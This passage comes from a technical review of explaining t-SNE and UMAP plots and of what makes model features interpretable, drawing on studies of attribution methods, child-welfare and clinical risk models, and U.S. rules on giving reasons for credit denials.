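p(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

qᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a × rᵢⱼ²ᵇ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from case i to its nearest neighbour, and a and b are constants that determine how tightly points can pack together. As no value depends on a sum over all pairs, a network can learn from small random samples of pairs. Sainburg and colleagues found that their parametric UMAP produced plots of similar quality to the ordinary kind. Ordinary UMAP software can also place new cases in an existing plot, which probably explains much of its advantage over t-SNE on the test images of clothing.

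The axes are still arbitrary, though. The second formula again contains only distances within the plot, so rotating, reflecting or shifting the plot does not change UMAP's objective. Storing a trained network fixes one orientation, much as storing the loadings fixes a set of principal components, so a model that uses the coordinates will work consistently. But a second network trained from different starting weights may produce a plot that is rotated or arranged differently, and the coefficients of a model built on the first plot would not apply to the second.

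UMAP shares most of the weaknesses that Bergam and colleagues found in t-SNE. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, so a constant added to all distances cancels out, as a constant added to all squared distances does in t-SNE. When they ran UMAP on the blood cells and on the impostor dataset, the clusters changed places between the two plots but looked equally distinct. UMAP was just as unstable as t-SNE on the 200 nearly equidistant points. It was less sensitive to a single added point, but several added points could change the shape of the clusters considerably.

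Draganov and Dohn (2024) give two simpler examples in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*. They took points scattered on a flat sheet in three dimensions and added a line of points at right angles to it. The PCA plot showed the change, but the UMAP plot stayed much the same. They then added 10 or 20 points to the surface of a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. This didn't alter the sheet's shape, but the UMAP plot changed a great deal. They find this troubling because researchers often use t-SNE and UMAP to explain what AI models have learned, and they list about 50 examples of such use. They think the most important quality in a tool for explanation is that it is explainable itself, and that both methods lack this quality.

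In the clothing test, the version of UMAP that used the class labels during training gave the strongest results. With only two coordinates, the classifier's test error was 16.2%, barely worse than with all 784 pixels. Such coordinates can be excellent features for a model, and a developer who needs a compact input and has a stored mapping may have good reason to use them. Pixels also serve a digit classifier well, although nobody can interpret pixel 378. But if a customer asks why coordinate 1 is 3.2, a developer using a parametric version can only point to the weights of a neural network, which can't easily be interpreted as loadings.

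## Can a t-SNE position be explained by the original variables?

A t-SNE coordinate has no loadings, but a point's position in the plot still depends on its original variables. A biologist who finds a cell in an unexpected cluster will want to know which genes account for its position. An explanation should address where the point lies relative to the others and which variables would move it if their values changed. The two coordinates themselves don't need explaining, since rotating or shifting the plot changes both without changing the relative positions.

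A principal component's loadings show how much each original variable contributes to it. t-SNE produces only a list of positions, so an explanation method first has to work out how the positions depend on the variables.

### Early attempts

Bibal, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining t-SNE Embeddings Locally by Adapting LIME*, created new cases between a chosen case and its neighbours, used t-SNE to place only these, and fitted a sparse linear model to the results. Because the orientation of the plot is arbitrary, they also searched for the rotation that gave the best sparse model. In a plot of 138 countries, one direction around Spain mainly followed purchasing power, healthcare and the number of women in parliament. The method found no solution around Denmark and Lithuania. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2021), in *Explaining dimensionality reduction results using Shapley values*, explained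 clusters instead. After someone marks the clusters in the plot, their method computes Shapley values from each case's distances to the cluster centres. It measures these distances in the original variables, so it no longer uses the positions in the plot.

Two later methods use t-SNE's formulas. Scicluna, Grenier and colleagues (2023), in *Toward computing attributions for dimensionality reduction techniques*, followed a small change in a variable through every step of the algorithm to find how it would move the case's point. Corbugy, Marion and Frénay (2024), in *Gradient-based explanation for non-linear non-parametric dimensionality reduction*, calculated the rate of this movement from the divergence that t-SNE minimises. Both methods assume that all the other points stay in place when one case changes.

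### FADEx: a linear map around each point

Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, need only the data and the finished plot. For a chosen case, FADEx finds the nearest neighbours in the original data and records how each one differs from the case, both in its variables (Δx) and in its plot position (Δy). It then fits a linear map

Δy ≈ J Δx

where J has one row per plot axis and one column per variable. A neighbour at distance r gets the weight exp(−r²/2σ²), where σ is the median distance, and a small penalty on large entries keeps the fit stable. If there are more than 50 variables, FADEx first runs PCA on the neighbourhood and then converts the slopes back with the chain rule.

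Each column of J is an arrow that shows where the point would go if one variable rose by one unit. Suppose that for one loan applicant, an extra standard deviation of income moves the point 3 units to the right, and an extra standard deviation of debt moves it 2 units to the right and 2 up. Then

J = [ 3 2 ; 0 2 ]

The next step is a singular value decomposition, which finds the change in the variables that moves the point furthest. Among all changes of length 1, this is a rise of 0.74 in income and 0.68 in debt, which moves the point by 3.81 units. The change at right angles to it, −0.68 in income and +0.74 in debt, moves the point by 1.57 units. The two distances are the singular values λ₁ and λ₂, and the two changes are the directions v₁ and v₂. FADEx combines them into one attribution per variable:

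φⱼ = |v₁ⱼ xⱼ| + (λ₂/λ₁) × |v₂ⱼ xⱼ|

If the applicant is one standard deviation above average on both variables, income gets 0.74 + 0.41 × 0.68 = 1.02 and debt gets 0.98.

The larger singular value also measures distortion. The plot stretches the neighbourhood in at least one direction if this value is above 1, and shrinks the neighbourhood if it is below 1. The scale of a t-SNE plot is arbitrary, so this threshold is meaningful only if the data and the plot share a scale. When Meneses and colleagues compared the measure with a simple ratio of distances, they rescaled every variable and both plot axes to run from 0 to 1. For t-SNE plots of seven datasets, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.37 to 0.92.

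### How good are the FADEx attributions?

To check the linear map, Meneses and colleagues fitted it to 70% of a case's neighbours and predicted the directions of the other 30%. The predictions were good with a suitable neighbourhood size, usually about 10% of the dataset, and improved at high perplexities, which make the plot smoother. In a dataset of 2,000 applicants, that is 200 neighbours, far more than the 30 that t-SNE is often set to preserve, so the explanation is less local than it sounds.

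The formula for φⱼ also multiplies each direction by the variable's value, so a variable with a value of zero contributes nothing to the explanation, even if a small change in it would move the point a long way. In effect, this compares the point with the average case when the variables are standardised, and with black when they are pixels.

Multiplying by the values also makes one of the tests easier to pass. Meneses and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 12 variables and three clusters, shifting four different variables in each cluster. In a UMAP plot of these data, FADEx gave the highest average attributions to the four shifted variables in every cluster. But the unshifted variables had average values of about 0.5, and the shifted ones about 2.5 or −1.5, so multiplying by the values would favour the shifted variables even if the linear map were useless.

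Ranking variables by the size of their values alone would have been a good comparison. Scicluna and colleagues included this comparison when they replaced highly ranked features of MNIST digits and reran t-SNE. Choosing features by slope times value disrupted the nearest neighbours most, but choosing them by value alone changed the overall distances in the plot slightly more.

In their own test on 8-by-8-pixel images of digits, Meneses and colleagues removed the 15 pixels that FADEx ranked highest for the digit 0. The zeros then moved to the middle of the t-SNE plot and mixed with the eights. Removing random pixels had less effect, which is evidence that the ranking is informative, but they did not try removing the brightest pixels.

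### MEDALLION: a network that copies the plot

Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, replace the missing formula with a neural network, called an encoder, that takes a case's variables and outputs a position. Parametric t-SNE also uses a network, but it makes a new plot, whereas this encoder copies an existing one. Training minimises

(1/n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

where yᵢ is the position that t-SNE gave case i and f(xᵢ) is the encoder's output. One version of the encoder comes from Chang, Zikry and Allen (2026), in *MEDAL*. It adds a second network, the decoder, which tries to reconstruct all the original variables from the two coordinates. A large reconstruction error marks a case that the plot represents badly. Chang and colleagues discard any encoder that does not match the plot almost exactly.

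Jung and colleagues then apply Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for neural networks. It starts from a baseline case x⁰ and moves in a straight line to the actual case x. The attribution of variable j for one coordinate is

(xⱼ − x⁰ⱼ) × (average slope of that coordinate with respect to xⱼ along the line)

For each coordinate, the attributions add up to the difference between the encoder's outputs for the case and for the baseline. Jung and colleagues give each variable a single score by adding the absolute values of its two attributions, one per axis.

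### Tests on digits and immune cells

Jung and colleagues first explained a t-SNE plot of digits with 64 pixels each. As a reference they trained two classifiers to recognise the digits, a neural network and a random forest, and computed which pixels these relied on. The average rank correlations between the explanations of the plot and those of the classifiers were these:

| Explanation of the t-SNE plot | Neural network | Random forest |
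|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Encoder with decoder | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Linear model with the best rotation (Bibal and colleagues) | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| LIMEADE (another local linear method) | 0.01 | 0.11 |

They also reprogrammed the gradient method of Corbugy and colleagues, but it ran for 14 hours and returned values near zero everywhere, so they left it out.

The encoders clearly did better than the alternatives, but the agreement is moderate, and it's hard to say how high it should be. The classifiers learned from the digit labels, which t-SNE never received, so an accurate explanation of the plot could differ from an accurate explanation of a classifier. Some agreement is also easy to get, because pixels near the edge are blank in almost every image and any sensible method will rank them low.

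The second test used immune cells, each described by 6,912 genes, from a study of the skin cancer melanoma. Biologists recognise many cell types by *marker genes*, which are active mainly in one type. The ten highest-scoring genes included the well-known markers CD79B and MS4A1 for B cells, and NKG7 and GNLY for natural killer cells, even though the natural killer cells did not form a separate region in the plot.

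These genes are unlikely to have reached the top ten by chance. But a marker gene is by definition much more active in one cell type than in others, so comparing average activity should find it too. Jung and colleagues don't report that comparison. Scicluna and colleagues made a similar one, using their gradient method on 2,374 genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19. Of 267 known marker mutations of the virus's variants, they found 229 using the attributions and 251 using the frequency of each mutation within a variant. Only three markers were found using the attributions alone. The simpler method was better for finding markers, but an attribution is meant to explain the plot, and agreement with known biology is only indirect evidence that it does.

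### What a rotation does to the scores

A good explanation of a t-SNE position should stay the same when someone turns the plot. FADEx passes this test. If R is the rotation, the fitted map changes from J to RJ, and

(RJ)ᵀ(RJ) = JᵀRᵀRJ = JᵀJ

The singular values and the directions v₁ and v₂ depend only on JᵀJ, so the attributions and the distortion measure stay the same when the plot is turned, with two exceptions. If the singular values are nearly equal, v₁ and v₂ become arbitrary, just like principal components with nearly equal variances. Rescaling each plot axis to run from 0 to 1 also makes the results depend on the plot's orientation, because turning a long, narrow plot changes its width and height.

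A sum of absolute attributions per axis does not survive. Suppose the encoder has learned the linear map from the loan example and the baseline is the average applicant. Income then has the attributions 3 and 0, and debt has 2 and 2. Turning the plot clockwise by 45 degrees changes them to 2.12 and −2.12 for income and 2.83 and 0 for debt:

| Score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute attributions, original plot | 3.00 | 4.00 |
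| Sum of absolute attributions, turned plot | 4.24 | 2.83 |
| FADEx attribution, either plot | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Length of the arrow, either plot | 3.00 | 2.83 |

Debt is the more important variable in one orientation and income in the other, although the applicants and their distances in the plot are the same. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared attributions solves this problem, because it gives the length of the arrow, which rotation does not change.

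The sum of absolute values is between 1 and 1.41 times this length, so a gene whose score is more than twice another's will still rank higher after any rotation of the plot. Rotation may change the order of genes with similar scores, including which of them just make the top ten.

Scicluna and colleagues explain a point's squared distance from the origin rather than scoring the two axes separately, because the axes have no clear meaning. Rotating the plot leaves this distance unchanged, but shifting the plot changes it. The distance also doesn't capture sideways movement. If the applicant lies directly above the origin and a small rise in income moves the point to the right, its distance barely changes, so income gets an attribution of zero.

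### Why matching the positions is not enough

Even if an encoder reproduces every position exactly, it may use the variables differently from t-SNE, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose income and savings have identical standardised values for every applicant. An encoder could reproduce the plot using only income, only savings or any mixture of the two, and Integrated Gradients would attribute the positions to whichever it used. t-SNE works from distances, and both variables contribute equally to them. FADEx handles this case better because its penalty on large entries gives identical variables identical slopes.

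This problem arises in practice because genes often rise and fall together. The melanoma data also contain more than twice as many genes as cells, based on the numbers Jung and colleagues give. With that many variables, even a linear formula can generally fit any set of positions, including random ones. Chang and colleagues rely on the fact that a large enough network can fit arbitrary targets. A close match is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has found the relationship that t-SNE used.

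Jung and colleagues point out that there are generally no true attributions to check against. Partial checks are still possible. One could train several encoders from different starting weights and see whether the same genes rank highest. Another option is to shuffle the positions among the cells and train a new encoder, much as Adebayo and colleagues shuffled labels to test heatmaps. If B cells still got the same top genes, the list would depend little on the plot. The most direct check is to change one variable for one case, rerun t-SNE from the old layout and see how far the point moves.

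Jung and colleagues also analysed 23,800 mouse brain cells. The top genes matched known markers for some types of neuron, but the top ten for astrocytes, a type of supporting cell that the decoder reconstructed badly, included no consistent markers. They advise caution in interpreting such badly reconstructed cells. They could recognise the astrocyte result as doubtful because other researchers had already identified the expected genes. With an unknown cell type, the reconstruction error would have been their only sign of a problem.

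### The same method on genes and on pixels

Jung and colleagues used the same kind of encoder, attribution method and score for the immune cells and the digits. For the B cells, the result is a list of gene names. A biologist can look up MS4A1 and learn that it encodes CD20, a protein on the surface of B cells that several lymphoma drugs target. The biologist could then check whether the protein is present in a cell whose position seems odd.

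For the digits, the result is 64 scores, one for each pixel. Jung and colleagues discuss two 1s that the encoder placed close to the 2s. Both came from the test images, which were not part of the t-SNE plot. The paper names the pixel in column 7 of row 8 as one reason for the placement. That pixel is near the right end of the bottom row, where the foot of a 2 often ends. A reader can work this out by picturing the grid and remembering what a 2 looks like, but the score doesn't include that information. Jung and colleagues therefore print the scores as images.

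The encoder for the digits may be just as accurate as the one for the cells, but the inputs make the difference. An attribution method assigns a number to each original variable, so its explanation can be no more meaningful than those variables. Applied to a t-SNE plot of the card-payment data, either FADEx or MEDALLION would trace a fraud's position back to columns such as V14, which would not help an investigator.

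FADEx shows the same contrast between named and unnamed variables. In a UMAP plot of 569 breast tumours, it ranked "mean concave points" and "mean area", two measurements of cell nuclei, as the most important variables for two malignant cases. Meneses and colleagues also applied it to photographs of cats and dogs, but there the variables were 512 unnamed outputs of an image-recognition network, so they had to show the ten most important ones as a heatmap over each photograph. The heatmaps revealed that some cats and dogs formed small separate clusters because of wire fences in the pictures. A person had to recognise the fences, and people can guess the wrong property when they interpret heatmaps this way.

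If people can trace the variables to something in the world, they can also find faults in the data. When Scicluna and colleagues first plotted the virus genomes, the clusters did not match the known variants. In several clusters, the genome positions with high attributions tended to have many missing values. t-SNE had partly grouped the genomes by these gaps. After the researchers filled the gaps with the reference sequence, the clusters generally followed the variants.

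### Labelling areas instead of axes

*VERA* (Poličar and Zupan, 2024) describes areas of the plot and gives no attributions for single points. The method divides each variable into ranges, such as petal lengths below 2.5 cm, and outlines the areas where cases in each range are concentrated. It merges outlines that largely overlap, discards variables that are spread evenly over the plot, and displays the most informative outlines with their labels. In a t-SNE plot of 1,470 fictional employees, the outlines showed that the three main clusters corresponded largely to departments and fields of education. If the plot is rotated, the outlines rotate with it and the labels stay the same.

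Poličar and Zupan tested VERA with 57 students, who answered questions about such plots using either its labels or Orange, an interactive data analysis program. The students were right 93% of the time with VERA and 91% with Orange, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about a third less time with VERA. Familiarity does not explain the gain in speed, because they already knew Orange and had only a short introduction to VERA.

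The user has to supply variables that people can interpret, and Poličar and Zupan note that images often need other solutions. These variables need not be the ones t-SNE used. For a plot of digits, someone could count the closed loops in each image and use VERA to outline the areas with none, one or two. The labels would be easy to understand, but they would not show that the loops determined the digits' positions, because t-SNE compared the images only pixel by pixel.

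## Is a readable name enough to make a feature meaningful?

A readable name can help make a feature meaningful, since a biologist can look up the gene MS4A1 but nobody can look up pixel 378 or V14. But a name is often not enough, and one well-documented failure involved social workers who had to decide which reports of child abuse to investigate.

### A linear model for child-welfare screeners

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county. A team of screeners usually spends five to ten minutes on a report, then either opens an investigation or files it. The county was introducing a model that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years and converts this into a risk score from 1 to 20. The model is a lasso regression, a linear model whose training penalises large coefficients and sets many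 of them to zero. Its 461 features include ages, earlier reports and past court cases. People made them by hand and described them in ordinary English.

In a formal study, 13 screeners read case descriptions alongside the score and a list, calculated with SHAP, of the features that had raised or lowered it. They found this list helpful in 92% of their case analyses, and each of the other displays helpful in less than 21%. Yet Zytek and colleagues later reported that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features themselves, rather than from details of the model or the type of explanation.

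Part of the problem was how the features were worded. A linear model needs a separate yes-or-no column for each category, so screeners had to make sense of lines such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Some features also overlapped. The model had the child's age as a number and a column for each age group, so "less than 1 year old" could get a large contribution while "age of child" got none.

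A third complaint was harder to fix. In one explanation, missing birth dates for two parents appeared to lower the risk considerably, which a screener "can't imagine is protective". The feature has a clear label, refers to the same thing in every file and is either yes or no, and it is easy to imagine two files that differ only in this feature. It still makes no sense as a reason for lower risk. Birth dates may be missing mainly for families who have had little contact with the agency, in which case the feature would describe the county's records more than the child's home, much like the missing CD319 values in Sontag's cancer data. The screeners couldn't tell from the explanation whether this was so.

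Zytek and colleagues merged the overlapping columns, added up their contributions, and replaced false statements with true ones, such as "child does not have siblings". They also showed only ten features by default. These changes address the wording and the overlap, but rewording can't make a missing birth date look like a protective factor.

The conclusion about features is based on the screeners' comments, not on a count of misunderstandings. When screeners explained why they distrusted a score, only two of the 12 answers the researchers sorted mentioned confusing information, while three said the model had ignored a key fact and three said the score contradicted the screener's own judgement. The study also used synthetic feature values to protect privacy, so it could not test whether better features lead to better decisions.

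### Raw logs and heartbeats

Security analysts had a different problem with named features. Some malware uses a domain generation algorithm to contact its controller. The malware and the attacker each compute the same list of internet addresses, the attacker registers one, and the malware tries addresses from the list until it connects. Zytek and colleagues describe a model that flags infected computers from features such as the number of failed address requests and the randomness of the addresses. The analysts preferred the raw logs because they had to investigate the particular addresses that a computer had tried to reach. They could see from a count of failed requests that something was wrong, but not which addresses to investigate.

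Six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years of experience, had a similar objection to a model that predicts complications after heart surgery. They found some summary features, such as average heart rate, less useful than the signals they summarise. An average of 80 beats per minute can come from a steady pulse or one that swings between 50 and 110, and a doctor might treat those patients very differently. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists who mostly liked SHAP charts still recommended adding normal ranges and a more dynamic view of measurements over time.

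### Five properties of a feature

Zytek and colleagues used these cases to separate several properties that people tend to lump together as "interpretable". Five of them matter most here:

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The label uses words or codes that the reader knows | "Mother is missing date of birth", but not "M_miss_DOB" |
| Understandable | The feature refers to something real that the reader can reason about | Age, but perhaps not the logarithm of humidity |
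| Meaningful | The reader has reason to believe that it is related to the outcome | Missing birth dates fail this test for a child's risk |
| Trackable | The reader can trace the value back to the raw data | An average heart rate shown with the original recording |
| Simulatable | The reader could recompute the value from the raw data | "Test grade over time" fails, since it could be a trend or a difference |

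Lipton applies "simulatable" to whole models, but here it describes a single feature. A feature can have some of these properties without having all of them. If a lender publishes the loadings of component 1, anyone can recompute it from income and debt, so it is trackable and simulatable, but an applicant may still be unable to reason about it.

Whether a feature is meaningful in this sense depends on the reader's existing beliefs, which can be wrong. A feature that looks irrelevant may be a real risk factor that nobody had noticed. Meaningfulness is therefore a poor test of whether a model is right, but it does predict whether the reader will accept the explanation.

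### What researchers mean by "interpretable features"

Researchers have mostly left the term "interpretable feature" undefined. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals and found 106 machine-learning papers published since 2015 that mention interpretable features or use an equivalent phrase. Forty-nine of them claimed to produce such features, but only 18 of those 49 gave a concrete definition. Across all 106 papers, 30 offered any definition or measure, and seven of those 30 equated interpretable features with features that people had chosen or made, or with similar ones. Every feature in the child-welfare model would meet that definition.

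Only one of the 106 papers measured the interpretability of features directly with users. Its researchers gave 35 online workers the definition and formula of each feature and asked them to calculate its value for new data. This tests whether a feature is simulatable, but a worker could calculate every value correctly without knowing why the feature should matter.

A more recent questionnaire covers more of these properties. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they understood what a feature means, how it is measured and why it might be related to the outcome. They refined and validated the scale with 1,440 participants. Their example of a bad feature is "character" in a loan refusal. An applicant knows the word but can't tell what the bank measured or how much of it would have been enough.

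The scale measures how well people think they understand a feature, and they may overestimate their understanding. It can still reveal problems that a developer would miss. In a later survey, for example, people gave "hearing (right)" a comparatively low score, perhaps because they did not understand its units.

### Converting features for the reader

The form of a feature that suits a model often doesn't suit a person. Zytek and colleagues therefore distinguish between the *model-ready* and the *interpretable* feature space. For example, one patch of land in a dataset on Colorado forests has an elevation of 3,179 metres. A model may receive the standardised value, 0.784, while a forester would rather read "subalpine", the name of the ecological zone.

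Pyreal, the conversion software by Zytek and colleagues, lets a developer mark each step as necessary for the model, the explanation method or the reader. For example, a house's latitude and longitude can become a set of yes-or-no columns for the model and "Oceanview (San Francisco)" for the buyer. In the software's user study, the model and the attribution method stayed the same and only the displayed features changed. The conversion raised the ratings given by people with little data experience, and it changed what participants complained about. Of the 23 who criticised the unconverted explanations, 21 had trouble understanding the features or their values, while nine people reported such trouble with the converted explanations. Seven comments on the converted explanations questioned the model's reasoning, for example by objecting that median income had too much influence, compared with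 one comment on the unconverted explanations.

Conversion helped people who work in real estate much less. They rated the converted explanations 2.88 out of 5 and the unconverted ones 2.72. One was puzzled by a total of 190 bedrooms, because each row of the data describes a block of houses and estate agents think about single homes. "Total bedrooms" is a readable label with an obvious unit, but this reader couldn't tell from it that the count covered a whole block.

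Conversion can also hide a feature's effect. Zytek and colleagues imagine a developer who buries the effect of race in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". In the credit example, age contributed −20 points and income +15. A lender that merged them into "personal circumstances" would report −5. The sum would be correct, but the applicant would never learn that age had contributed −20.

### Labels that are clear but wrong

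A readable label can also make a fault harder to notice. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) gave 21 people, two thirds of them computer science students, explanations of a model that predicts Californian house prices. Each participant worked with the original data and a faulty version, using LIME for one and SHAP for the other. In the faulty version, Weber had swapped the labels of longitude, one of the most important features, and the number of households, one of the least important. Latitude therefore seemed to matter a great deal and longitude hardly at all, which is odd because both describe the same location. Weber had also replaced the median income in a quarter of the records with house values above 200,000.

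Only two participants found one of the faults using SHAP, and only one did using LIME. On average, participants found the explanations plausible and felt confident in the model. The sample was small and mostly inexperienced, but the result is easy to believe. It seems reasonable that the number of households would affect house prices, so readers had no reason to question the label. Anyone who checked the raw values could have found the swap at once, because a block can't have −122 households.

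### From words to symptoms

An explanation made of readable words can still be hard to interpret. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed SHAP attributions for a model that estimates the risk of psychosis from interview transcripts, and showed them to 28 clinical experts in several formats. A chart of the most influential single words got an average interpretability rating of 2.18 out of 5. A chart that combined the attributions into scores for symptoms, such as ideas of guilt, got 3.71, and adding a short written summary to that chart raised the rating to 4.32.

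This is close to a test of the features alone, because the word and symptom charts show attributions from the same kind of model. But the symptom chart is shorter, and Fong and colleagues designed it with clinicians, so the gain doesn't come only from better features. The ratings also don't measure whether the experts understood the model correctly. Still, the explanation for the low rating of single words is plausible. A clinician wants to know what the patient said about guilt, and a word such as "always" could come from a sentence about anything.

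Diagnosis codes raise the same issue. *xMICD* (2026) tests several ways of representing a patient's diagnoses in models that predict death in intensive care. With raw codes, a specialist can recognise an entry such as J96.00 as respiratory failure, but the explanation is spread over many codes. Grouping the codes by disease makes the explanation tidier, while turning them into lists of numbers produces dimensions without names. *xMICD*'s own features measure how similar a patient's diagnoses are to each disease group. These features have clinical names, but a doctor would still have to learn whether a similarity of 0.6 is high.

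In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), a language model described SHAP results in words suited to the situation. Laypeople reported the clearest improvement in understanding, while experts saw little difference between these descriptions and generic text because they could already read the chart.

### Features that language models write

Developers can also ask a language model to invent the features. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) cites several studies in which language models propose new features from the column names and a description of the task. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), language models compare pairs of items and give reasons for their choices. A statistical model condenses those reasons into a short list of features, which retained most of the predictive information and matched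 the accuracy of established methods.

*LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) adds ten such features to tables that come with text. In one dataset, the most important feature was a rating of a title's spelling and capitalisation, with an average absolute SHAP value of 1.10, compared with 0.67 for the best hand-made feature. The paper concludes that SHAP can now break decisions down into "transparent audit trails".

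A readable name doesn't guarantee that a feature measures only what it is named for. A reader can trace the spelling rating back to the title, so it is trackable, but can't recompute it, because it comes from a language model's judgement. If the language model tended to rate titles on popular topics higher, the spelling feature would also carry information about the topic, just as the "black wings" unit also separated crows from blackbirds. An auditor would have to compare a sample of the ratings with human ratings before trusting the name.

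### What a refused applicant has a right to know

A principal component is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a model's inputs have changed since last month, but not for a refused loan applicant, who has a legal right to reasons in the United States. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must respond to a completed application within 30 days. Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* that a lender who refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just state that the applicant's score was too low.

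The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But the closest item on a standard form isn't enough if it differs from the real reason. In an example from the commentary, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) applies the same principle to an applicant with a good income. "Insufficient income" would be inaccurate because the bank's concern was whether the income would continue.

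These requirements remain in place despite some recent changes. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex to reveal them. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), but left the underlying regulation, Regulation B, in place. The core changes in an April 2026 revision of Regulation B concern indirect discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. They do not include the duty to give reasons, and coverage in the ABA Banking Journal still treated that duty as in force in July.

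None of these passages mentions principal components, so how they apply to computed features is a matter of interpretation. A lender that gave "component 1" as a reason would name the factor it had scored, but the name would hardly be specific. If it wrote "income" because income has a large loading on that component, it would be close to ticking the nearest item on a form. It is safer to explain the whole pipeline in terms of the original variables and take the reasons from that explanation.

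Even then, the lender has to choose the attribution method with care. For the applicant with an income of $70,000 and a debt of $25,000, the version of Shapley values that accounts for correlations gave income a positive attribution. A lender that used this version and listed every factor that raised the risk would name income as a reason. The applicant would naturally conclude that the income was too low, although a higher income lowers the risk in this model. The notice need not explain how a factor counted, so it might not correct that mistake.

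Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and to give them a way to correct errors. A customer could spot a wrong debt figure, but not an error in an unnamed column like V14 in the card-fraud data.

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, experts asked for more information about the individual features in SHAP charts. But one of them thought customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, because they would know where to inquire further. This works for a feature like "debt", since the customer can ask which debts the bank counted, but it is hard to see what they could ask about "component 1".

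### Do meaningful features cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether explainability reduces accuracy. According to *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), some hold that more explainable models are simpler and therefore less accurate, while others accept this in theory but say that it seldom happens in practice. Most of that debate concerns the type of model. Whether choosing better features reduces accuracy is a separate question, which the same group tested in a second paper.

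For Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, people rated the features of two datasets, one on telecom customers who might leave and one on medical signs of smoking. The researchers then trained a random forest on the five most informative features of each dataset. They trained another on the five most understandable features among the eight or nine most informative. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two possible outcomes, came out as follows:

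| Features | Telecom | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Five most informative | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Five understandable and informative | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| All features (19 or 24) | 73.3% | 83.1% |

Choosing understandable features barely lowered performance. In the smoking data, this meant using age and weight instead of the liver enzyme GTP and serum creatinine. Using only five features kept the explanations short but lowered performance on that data by nearly eight points. The comparison is rough because the models in the last row used default settings, while the others were tuned. In the telecom data, the short feature lists did no worse than the full one.

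Participants who saw two explanations of the same case also tended to prefer the one with more understandable features, choosing it in 185 of 300 telecom comparisons and 200 of 300 medical ones. But when others rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the averages differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points, which could be due to chance. Each set of features also had its own model, so the explanations could differ in more than their vocabulary.

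Meaningful units may improve accuracy. When Fong and colleagues divided the interviews by symptom before giving them to a language model called BERT, accuracy rose from 83.9% to 91.8%. Part of this gain probably came from an easier test set. BERT was better at recognising people at risk than healthy people, and the published percentages fit a test set with 48 healthy people in 174 interviews for the undivided version, but 31 in 171 for the divided one. With the same share of healthy people as in the undivided version's test set, the divided version would have scored about 89%, still a gain of five points.

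However, Shen's small decision tree for handwritten digits did much worse with named features than with raw pixels, though his five features were crude. Zytek and colleagues also warn that a model restricted to features people already find meaningful can't reveal unexpected patterns, some of which could be valuable to science.

The missing birth dates show why a test score may not be enough to judge a feature. Removing that feature would probably lower the child-welfare model's accuracy on the county's past cases, since the lasso had given it weight. But if the pattern comes from the county's old record-keeping, the model could become less reliable once staff started filling in the dates, and a test on the old records would not reveal this.
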